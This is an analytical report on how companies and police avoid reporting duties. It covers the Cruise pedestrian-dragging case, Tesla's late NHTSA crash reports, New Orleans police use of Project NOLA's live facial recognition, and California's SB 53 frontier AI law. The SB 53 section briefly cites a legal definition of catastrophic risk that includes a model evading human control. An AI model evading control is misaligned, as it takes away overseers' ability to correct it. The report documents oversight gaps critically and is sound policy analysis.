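Manufacturers certify their own cars and can sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which looks for defects afterwards. Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was driving or helping to drive. What a company must report depends on the system's level of automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale.

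| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | NHTSA's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drive | Driver assistance, outside the order |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged in driving | Driver assistance |
| 3 | Drives in some circumstances | Take over when the system asks | Automated driving system |
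| 4 | Drives by itself within set limits | Nothing within those limits | Automated driving system |
| 5 | Drives by itself everywhere | Nothing | Automated driving system |

A car's automation level depends on how the manufacturer divides the work between car and person, not on how well the car drives. Two cars that behave almost identically could therefore have different levels if only one manufacturer tells the driver to keep watching the road.

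At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), allows five days and drops the update. It covers a Level 2 crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle is towed, and send monthly reports on many minor collisions.

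Two definitions make the order harder to avoid. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back just before impact. A company has "notice" of a crash when it receives information about it from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified that information.

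California also requires permits for autonomous vehicles, starting at Level 3. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the vehicles may carry paying passengers. Companies that test these vehicles have had to report collisions to the DMV and disclose how often the technology disengaged. A company that sells a Level 2 system needs no autonomous-vehicle permit and files neither report.

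### The San Francisco crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The fullest account of what Cruise did next comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. Executives concentrated on correcting early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. Meanwhile, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the first meetings with officials.

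| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | A director tells colleagues in an internal channel that the car moved again and dragged the pedestrian |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to a 45-second video that shows the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA online, but the video keeps failing and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the DMV, again without mentioning the dragging |
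| About 12:30 p.m. | Cruise telephones the CPUC and does not mention it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report with NHTSA, leaving out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport officials see the video clearly and ask about the second movement |

Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much of the video the DMV saw. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting said they had played the full video, though with connection problems. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The CPUC's analyst and the Cruise employee who called her also disagree about whether he offered to show her the video.

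Officials found the omission through other sources. NHTSA says it discovered the missing details by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise did not send the DMV a written collision report with a description of the crash. It believed the form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a deployment permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, California required less crash reporting for deployed cars than for cars in testing, and the DMV depended on what Cruise chose to tell it in meetings.

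### What the written reports left out

On its form, NHTSA asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In its one-day report, Cruise described the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and the Cruise car then hitting her, but not what the car did after it first stopped. Cruise repeated this account in its ten-day report and added that there were no updates. It first described the car's second movement in an updated report on 3 November.

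A paralegal drafted the first report and told investigators that he had not known about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to several colleagues, including a deputy general counsel. Notes from a meeting that morning record her view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

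The second report looks more like neglect. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the crash, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean the report needed no changes and filed it without asking a lawyer.

Some employees argued that the report only had to notify NHTSA of the collision, not of what the car did afterwards. The words "post-crash details" rule out that reading, as Quinn Emanuel also concluded. Even in November, one of Cruise's lawyers thought the updated report did not need to mention the dragging because a recall notice soon would. The company's chief legal officer had a mention of it added to the report after GM pressed for the change.

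### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Staff had planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

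The best evidence for this view is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours, before it filed the incomplete report. A company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do that. The afternoon meeting with city officials also shows that the plan could work. When the video played properly, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes.

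But staff knew that the plan had failed in the NHTSA meeting. A Cruise lawyer who attended wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Someone then marked the question about that movement "[Not discussed]" in the team's notes. After the DMV meeting, one employee reportedly said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that such relief does not prove that staff had intended to deceive beforehand. That is fair, but it does not excuse the decision to stay silent afterwards, when a phone call would have corrected the false impression. A bad internet connection also cannot explain an omission from a written report.

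Ten months after that investigation, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission carries more legal weight than the finding of a law firm that worked for Cruise and did not interview any regulators. But it was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid a trial, so it is not evidence of what each employee was thinking. Most plausibly, nobody planned a cover-up before the meetings, but people who knew about the dragging let a misleading report go to NHTSA.

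### The penalties

| Date | Authority | Outcome for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | CPUC | A penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | A consent order with a $1.5 million civil penalty |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | A deferred prosecution agreement with a $500,000 criminal fine |

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the company's cars might not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian, and because its failure to disclose the dragging had hindered the DMV's oversight. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers in California, but it stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 driving systems to change the software.

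The California Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Cruise eventually told the commission in writing that the car had pulled out of the lane, but not that the car had dragged someone, although the accompanying video showed this. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. The final penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* covered both incomplete reports. It required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and to regularly send information about its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. Cruise had reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

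NHTSA did not explain how it arrived at $1.5 million, but the law counts each day of a violation separately. The first report was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, that comes to

(31 + 23) × $27,874 ≈ $1.5 million

Under the deferred prosecution agreement, which is not a conviction, prosecutors filed the charge but agreed not to pursue it if Cruise met its obligations for three years. These obligations include annual reports on a safety compliance programme.

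The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is little for a company of GM's size. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce in December 2023, and a year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and the competition. In the deterrence condition pF ≥ b, the suspension raised F much more than the fines did. A regulator can only threaten suspension against a company that needs its permission to operate, and Tesla did not need an autonomous-vehicle permit to sell Level 2 software in California.

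### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on 19 August 2025. NHTSA (2025) wrote that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The order required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others one after another.

Claims Journal (2025) described the crashes as involving driver-assistance technology. Tesla said the delay in reporting them was due to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The audit is meant to establish why the reports were late, whether any are still missing or incomplete, and whether the fix works.

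Whether Tesla broke the order depends partly on what the fault was. The deadline runs from the day a company receives notice, not from the crash. If cars failed to transmit their data and nobody else told Tesla about the crashes, Tesla could argue that the reports were on time. If the data reached Tesla's servers and its software failed to pass it to the right staff, that argument is weak, because the current definition of notice includes information from vehicles and internal sources. Police letters, customer complaints or lawsuits about the same crashes would weaken it further.

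If the fault was accidental, the late reports were non-compliance rather than evasion. Their arrival in a single batch fits Tesla's account, since a company that repairs a broken data feed would find many old crashes at once. It would also fit a company that had known about the backlog and put off dealing with it. Internal records of when staff first noticed the problem could show which explanation is correct.

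NHTSA sent Tesla requests for information on 25 September and 10 October 2025. The October letter is the latest public document from the audit, and NHTSA has not announced any finding or penalty since. If NHTSA finds violations, the penalty for a report 90 days late could be up to $2.5 million at the current daily rate, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The longer deadlines introduced in 2025 would not help Tesla with older crashes, because NHTSA can still enforce the earlier versions of the order.

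### Tesla's Level 2 classification

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer, brake and make turns on city streets but requires the driver to keep watching. In late 2020 Tesla told the California DMV that an early version was a Level 2 system and therefore not autonomous under the state's rules. That classification kept customers' cars out of the state's collision and disengagement reports.

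Tesla has a good case on the definitions. A system that needs constant supervision is Level 2 even if it rarely makes a mistake, and the driver remains responsible. The same definitions apply to other carmakers' driver-assistance systems. Tesla must also still report the serious crashes to NHTSA.

Tesla told regulators that its cars were not autonomous, but critics point out that it has long promoted its driver-assistance software to buyers as a step towards cars that need no driver. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of these features had been deceptive, and gave the company time to correct the marketing before any suspension.

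The federal order partly addresses this problem by treating a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, even when a safety operator is on board. A critic could argue that Tesla's customers are testing such a prototype. Tesla could reply that it sells a finished driver-assistance product and that a later driverless version is a separate product. The clause works well for a developer's own test fleet, but less well for software that customers have bought and use every day.

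Whether Tesla's Level 2 classification is avoidance or avoision depends on how people use the cars, much as the insurer's case depended on how recruiters used the hiring tool whose recommendations they had to approve. If drivers watch the road and intervene in time, their supervision removes much of the danger that California's rules address. If the software is so good that they stop paying attention, the state gets no reports on a risk similar to the one it regulates. Nothing suggests that Tesla chose Level 2 solely to avoid paperwork, and that level also leaves responsibility with the driver and lets Tesla sell the software without an autonomous-vehicle permit.

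Mistakes about automation levels also affect the federal data. NHTSA says companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the errors. Errors in both directions suggest that confusion is part of the cause, because a company trying to reduce its duties would make only one of these mistakes.

### Robotaxis and the current order

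Tesla cannot rely on a Level 2 label for cars that have no driver. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a file on a petition to investigate alleged speeding near schools, estimates that Tesla has 1,000 robotaxis and describes them as running an automated driving system. Tesla therefore has to report many minor robotaxi crashes that it would not have to report for a customer's car. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

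In an inquiry separate from late crash reports, NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) required the company to state the automation level of each vehicle covered and an officer to sign the answers under oath. Falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. A similar oath could also strengthen other rules that rely on companies to classify their own systems, including the EU's.

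Tesla's permits differ from state to state. In August 2026 Nevada authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during the first year of its permit, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Waymo and Aviari may each run up to 1,000. In California, Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still needed safety drivers, according to a company report for the end of 2025 summarised in June by IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), a Chinese technology news item.

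The federal order runs for three years from April 2025. While an earlier version was in force, NHTSA announced that it would propose making the reporting duties permanent, according to Mondaq. In 2026 it was seeking to renew its approval to collect reports under the existing order. Consumer Reports objected to the 2025 changes, which ended reporting of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed car. It wanted NHTSA to strengthen the programme instead.

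### False, late and missing reports

A false report, a late one and a category that requires none leave regulators with different problems.

| Problem | What the regulator receives | How it can find out | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | A report on time, without an important fact | Compare the report with video, vehicle data or witnesses | That the fact was required, and for a crime that the company acted with intent |
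| Late report | A report after the deadline | Compare the dates of the crash, the notice and the report | When the company had notice |
| No duty to report | Nothing | Look for crashes in other records | That the company chose the wrong category |

A false report can do lasting harm because it looks complete. NHTSA had Cruise's video, but someone had to compare it with the written report. Staff who read only the report would have concluded that the car hit a pedestrian it could not avoid and then stopped. Requiring companies to attach the video and vehicle data to every report of a serious injury would make this check easier. This requirement would matter even more for outsiders, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the written description confidential.

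NHTSA can tell that a crash report is late once it arrives, but the delay can hide a pattern while there is still time to act. Suppose a software update causes ten crashes in March. If four reports arrive on time and six arrive in September, NHTSA may see too few in spring to open an investigation, and the cars will keep running the faulty software all summer. Having cars send crash data automatically would help, if somebody checks for cars that have stopped sending it.

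When a company's cars fall into a category that requires no crash reports, the regulator has no false statement to disprove or missed deadline to punish. Public figures can also mislead. If a state list includes collisions involving one company's test cars but omits those involving cars driven by another company's customers, the second company looks safer, even though the list doesn't show how many crashes its cars had.

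California could close this gap by requiring reports on any system that steers and controls speed on city streets. That would cover many ordinary cars, and reports of minor damage would make the useful reports hard to find. The federal approach requires Level 2 reports only for serious crashes. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if companies learn of those crashes and report them on time.

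## Facial recognition by the New Orleans police

For about two years, the New Orleans police department left live facial recognition out of the reports it had to give the city council. A city ordinance limited how the police could use the technology, but a private non-profit ran the cameras and software and sent matches to officers' phones.

### What the city allowed and forbade

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database and returns likely matches. Police usually use it after a crime to identify someone on a recording. Live facial recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and raises an alert when a face resembles one on a watch list.

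The city had already had a dispute over what counts as using facial recognition. Officials said for years that New Orleans did not have the technology. The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020) reported that the police admitted in November 2020 to getting searches from state and federal partners. A spokesman said that when the department denied that it "employed" such software, it might have meant that it did not own any. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called this "a distinction without a difference". According to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use*, detectives had followed a formal procedure for sending requests to the state police since 2018. The council banned the technology in December 2020.

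In July 2022, after a rise in homicides, the council reversed the ban, and two weeks later it added restrictions that members called guardrails. The first draft would have required officers to get a judge's approval for each search. The judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, so the council dropped the requirement, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). That left the council dependent on quarterly reports, in which the police had to disclose how often they requested searches, information about the suspects and whether an arrest followed.

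Under the ordinance, officers must send a still image to a state-run "fusion center" in Baton Rouge, where several agencies share intelligence. Examiners there run the search and return a match only if at least two of them agree. The New Orleans Police Department's policy, *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), also requires a supervisor to approve each request and the officer to certify that other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed. Requests must go through the department's Intelligence Unit and concern specific people, mainly suspects in violent crimes. The policy forbids using facial recognition "as a surveillance tool".

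These steps exist because the software makes mistakes. A false match in Louisiana led to the arrest of Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to the state. He spent nearly a week in jail. Live scanning gives the software many more chances to be wrong. If cameras scanned 50,000 people a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, they would flag five innocent people every day, and officers would have minutes to check each match before the person walked away.

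### Live alerts from Project NOLA

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. It connects about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches to a control room at the University of New Orleans. In early 2023, after a local woman left the group $87,000, Lagarde began adding cameras that recognise faces, and the network came to have more than 200 of them. (Lagarde has also given 2022 as the starting date.)

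Lagarde and a colleague chose the people on the cameras' watch list, partly from public police alerts. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers, who looked the person up, went there and tried to make an arrest. Officers had signed up for the app individually, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). They could not search the system themselves or change the watch list.

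The city paid Project NOLA nothing and had no contract with it, so the council had no purchase or agreement to approve. The quarterly reports covered requests officers made through the official channel, but an alert on an officer's phone generated no request form. Lagarde, who is neither a city employee nor a contractor, had no duty to report to the council. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, said Project NOLA also did not have to share information about matches that could be critical evidence in court.

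Private ownership may weaken constitutional limits too. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worried that private surveillance would get round the warrant requirement for following someone continuously. He called the arrangement a "shell game" in NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), and compared it with the police practice of buying personal files from data brokers.

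### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) brought the alerts to wide public attention that May. Its reporters found that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023, including the arrests of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Officers did not mention facial recognition in their reports on most of the arrests for which the police released detailed records. The department included none of the cases in its reports to the council.

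| | Route set by the ordinance | Project NOLA's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| What the software searches for | The person in one still image | Anyone on a watch list who passes a camera |
| Who approves it | A police supervisor | Nobody in the city government |
| Who checks the match | At least two trained examiners | The officers who receive the alert |
| What the council learns | Details of each request, every quarter | Nothing |
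| Arrests | One between October 2022 and spring 2025 | At least 34 since early 2023, by Project NOLA's count |

The last row shows much of the attraction. Investigators had complained that the official route was slow and often produced no match, and they rarely used it. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police* reports 19 requests in all of 2023. But the figure of 34 comes from Project NOLA's own Facebook posts, and nobody can verify it because the city kept no count. It also leaves out any false matches, which the group would have little reason to publicise.

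In one 2024 case, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde used a tool that recognises clothing to find better footage of the suspect, ran facial recognition on it and gave the detective a possible name. The detective matched the name to photographs on social media and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list, and a few days later an alert led officers to him in the French Quarter. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify the suspect but did not mention either use of facial recognition.

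A police sergeant who oversees legal research replied that the detective had asked only for videos, and that Lagarde sometimes overstates the technology's role. That may be true of some cases, which is a reason to want the police's own record of what happened. The ordinance was supposed to provide that record.

### The pause and the released emails

Anne Kirkpatrick, the head of the department, paused the alerts in early April 2025, after a captain identified them as a possible problem. The Post had begun requesting records about the alerts in February. In an email on 8 April, Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to keep them off until she was sure that the app met "all the requirements of the law and policies".

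The pause stopped the app, but Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said that they passed the locations of wanted people to the police by phone, text and email. In December 2025 Lagarde described these messages to NPR as "unsolicited" tips.

Emails from November 2025 suggest that officers were also asking for help. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU analysis published in April, draws on thousands of pages that Matthew Wollenweber, a local security engineer and privacy activist, obtained through records requests. Officers were still sending Lagarde photographs so that the system could locate suspects. One officer wanted footage from before a robbery of a suspect wearing a particular bag.

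In a message to a detective on 5 November, Lagarde wrote that Kirkpatrick had visited and that Project NOLA would probably soon be able to "switch PN back on" for the department. He added that he had reactivated the detective's account. His message implies that at least one officer had regained some access while the official pause was still in force, though it is unclear what the account allowed her to do.

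Wollenweber has received no records from after November. Stanley acknowledges having no proof that officers used the system after that, but presumes they did because nothing indicates that they stopped. Wollenweber adds that the department never ordered them to stop. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the emails. The network was still running in August 2026, when Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described new cameras going up around the city.

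Wollenweber also filed complaints against the officers who had sent photographs. The department dismissed the complaints, saying that a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. This repeats the argument of 2020. It is hard to accept because the department's own policy covers "all requests for use of or access to facial recognition software" and sends every one through the Intelligence Unit. A later paragraph requires a further approval for requests to other jurisdictions, the state and federal agencies. The department could point out that this list leaves out Project NOLA, but the paragraph does not exempt requests to anyone it leaves out.

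### The defence

A police spokesman told the Post that the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of AI systems linked to Project NOLA's cameras. Jason Williams, the district attorney, who had sponsored the 2020 ban as a council member, compared Lagarde's calls to a tip from a neighbour, "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window" and reporting a crime.

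The comparison fits an unsolicited call about a crime in progress. It fits poorly when the detective supplied the pictures, as in the phone case, or when officers had installed an app to receive matches. Miss Johnson also cannot recognise everyone on a watch list at 200 places at once.

Lagarde says that he was open about facial recognition from the start, and the evidence partly supports him. Project NOLA announced some of its successes on Facebook, and the Post used those posts to identify arrests, but Lagarde admits that he posts only a small fraction of the matches. The police did most of the concealing, in arrest reports and in reports to the council.

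He also argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. A French Quarter bar owner who hosts a camera told NPR that he and his staff feel safer. But the people who walk past the cameras did not choose to take part, and many do not know that the cameras can identify them.

Supporters' best example came in May 2025, when ten men escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA says that its cameras found two of them within ten minutes of the state police sending it the escapees' details, and that this led to one arrest. Live recognition probably helped, but the example does not show that the police needed to keep its use out of their reports.

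On the whole, the evidence suggests more than avoision. If the ordinance covers the alerts, as its ban on surveillance suggests, officers who acted on them broke it, and any who deliberately left the technology out of arrest reports seem to have evaded it. Some may have thought that a free app from a familiar source needed no approval. Kirkpatrick has said only that the cooperation might violate the ordinance, and no court appears to have decided the question.

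### The attempt to legalise live alerts

Council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have allowed live facial recognition in searches for missing people and investigations of 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, reported that the city could have signed a contract with Project NOLA or built its own system. Kirkpatrick preferred a city-built system, for a reason close to the critics' argument. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told NPR.

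In *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) objected that the council would be rewarding a department that had failed to follow modest limits, and urged the council to restore the 2020 ban. The proposal barred the use of the data for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law in force since August 2025 makes it a felony for local officials to refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. A city-run system would be easier for the council to supervise but might also give those agencies easier access to the data. Lagarde promised to refuse searches for immigration enforcement, though the ACLU of Louisiana pointed out that the agencies could subpoena his data.

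After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025, and a campaign spokesperson said it needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council does not appear to have passed a replacement, so the 2022 rules still apply. It did require quarterly public reports on police drones in August 2026, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). In May 2025, Kirkpatrick announced a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches seemed wrong, but the department does not appear to have published any findings.

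### Searches borrowed from other agencies

Police in Austin and San Francisco have also relied on others to run facial recognition for them. Both cities had banned police from using it, but the Post reported in 2024 that officers covertly asked colleagues in neighbouring towns to run searches. These requests were occasional, whereas the New Orleans police had a continuous service from a private group. In all three cities, the rules restricted the local police force's use of the technology, but its officers got results from an organisation the rules did not cover. Chinese laboratories used a similar gap when they rented chips they could not import.

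Federal agencies may soon make such borrowing easier. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a plan by the US Department of Homeland Security to give local police the facial recognition tool that immigration agents use. A city that forbids its police to buy such software would have to decide whether the ban covers a tool that the federal government provides for free.

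A city ordinance also cannot control what other governments do on the city's streets. Project NOLA kept sending alerts to the Louisiana State Police and federal agencies after the pause. Kirkpatrick called this a "double standard", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

### A rule that covers results

The city's 2020 ban nearly solved the problem. It covered both prohibited technologies and "information derived from" them, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). The police could still use evidence from facial recognition if the city had neither produced nor requested it and nobody had generated it "with the knowledge of" the city or its officials. Under that wording, it is fairly clear whether the ban covered the later conduct, except in the last case.

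| How the police get the match | Position under the 2020 wording |
|---|---|
| State police use their own system on their own case, then send the file | Allowed, if the city neither asked nor knew |
| A detective sends Project NOLA a photograph to search for | Barred, because the city asked |
| An officer signs up for live alerts | Barred, because the officer asked for them |
| Project NOLA phones with a tip that nobody requested | Unclear, because the police know in general how it finds people |

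A strict reading of "knowledge" would close the gap in the last row but would also block ordinary cooperation. Suppose the state police are searching for a kidnapped child and tell the city that they are about to run a suspect's photograph through their software. Because the city's officers would know about the photograph search in advance, they could not act on the result, although they could have if nobody had told them beforehand.

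A better rule would treat officers as using facial recognition whenever they request a match or act on one, whoever ran the software. Officers could still respond to a tip they had not requested, but they would have to record its source, include it in the quarterly report and disclose it to the defence. A standing arrangement, such as an app account or a regular exchange of photographs, would need a written agreement and the council's approval. The rule would not cover calls from witnesses or ordinary camera footage.

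An undated draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would require officers to log requests and uses that go through "any outside entity". It would also require written agreements with outside bodies that have access to the technology. Officers could still argue that an unsolicited tip is neither a request nor a use, and so doesn't need to be logged. The draft also drops the ban on surveillance and lets officers use facial recognition to find people, for example those with an outstanding arrest warrant.

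Enforcement would remain difficult because a caller can give a suspect's location without explaining how the software found it. Fines would not deter a police department much, since taxpayers would pay them. Kirkpatrick seemed more worried about losing cases against violent criminals because officers had broken the rules. That risk depends on defendants learning that facial recognition was used, so disclosing its use in arrest reports is especially important.

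The council could also have an auditor look for searches that officers had not reported. Lagarde says he asks for a case number with every facial recognition request from law enforcement, and the auditor could match those numbers against the department's own request forms. In December 2025 he was also planning a website to show how many requests each agency makes. Project NOLA has no legal duty to hand over the case numbers, but it has put some of its cameras on city property with the police's permission, and the city could make that permission conditional on sharing the numbers.

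## OpenAI and California's frontier AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the companies that build the largest AI models to write their own safety rules and follow them. The law took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI denies. In July, OpenAI's models were involved in a serious security incident that the law reportedly did not require the company to report. Officials depend heavily on OpenAI's staff for information the company doesn't publish. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

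### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a different AI safety bill, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). SB 53 covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

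The law is about catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in an online archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

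| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Continuous, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish and justify any material change to the framework | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from the large ones | By the day of release |
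| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

A large developer that breaches these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a breach can publish its evidence but cannot sue the company under this law. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

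### Rules that the company writes

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. SB 53 does not set these thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. A developer that promises little therefore has little to comply with and takes on less legal risk than rivals that promise more.

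OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI is to halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided it says so publicly and remains more careful than the rival.

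Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not commit OpenAI to any particular way of reducing risk. That may be too harsh a reading of the promise to halt development, but the promise involves so many exceptions and judgement calls that a prosecutor would have trouble proving a breach.

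A developer can also change its own rules. It then has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, but the state does not have to approve the change or accept the justification. A company could apparently weaken a promise, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later.

Some developers have gone further and written a separate document for the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Making the case for the Midas Project, the group that later accused OpenAI, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's new document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. According to Not For Private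 Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the framework leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level and largely covers models that OpenAI releases to others.

Keeping two documents is lawful, and a company can reasonably want to limit its legal duties to those it is sure it can meet while it experiments with more ambitious ones. But the legislature wrote SB 53 because developers had already published voluntary frameworks and it wanted more consistent reporting. If the definite promises all end up in the document that the state cannot enforce, the arrangement is avoision. The law does limit this by forbidding materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which seems to include statements about a voluntary policy. A company that falsely claimed to be following such a policy could still face a penalty.

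Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, considers the law's lack of detailed instructions a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the standards but objects to companies writing them alone. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and said it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic gave in. The same pressure would exist at any company that both sets a threshold and decides whether its product has crossed it.

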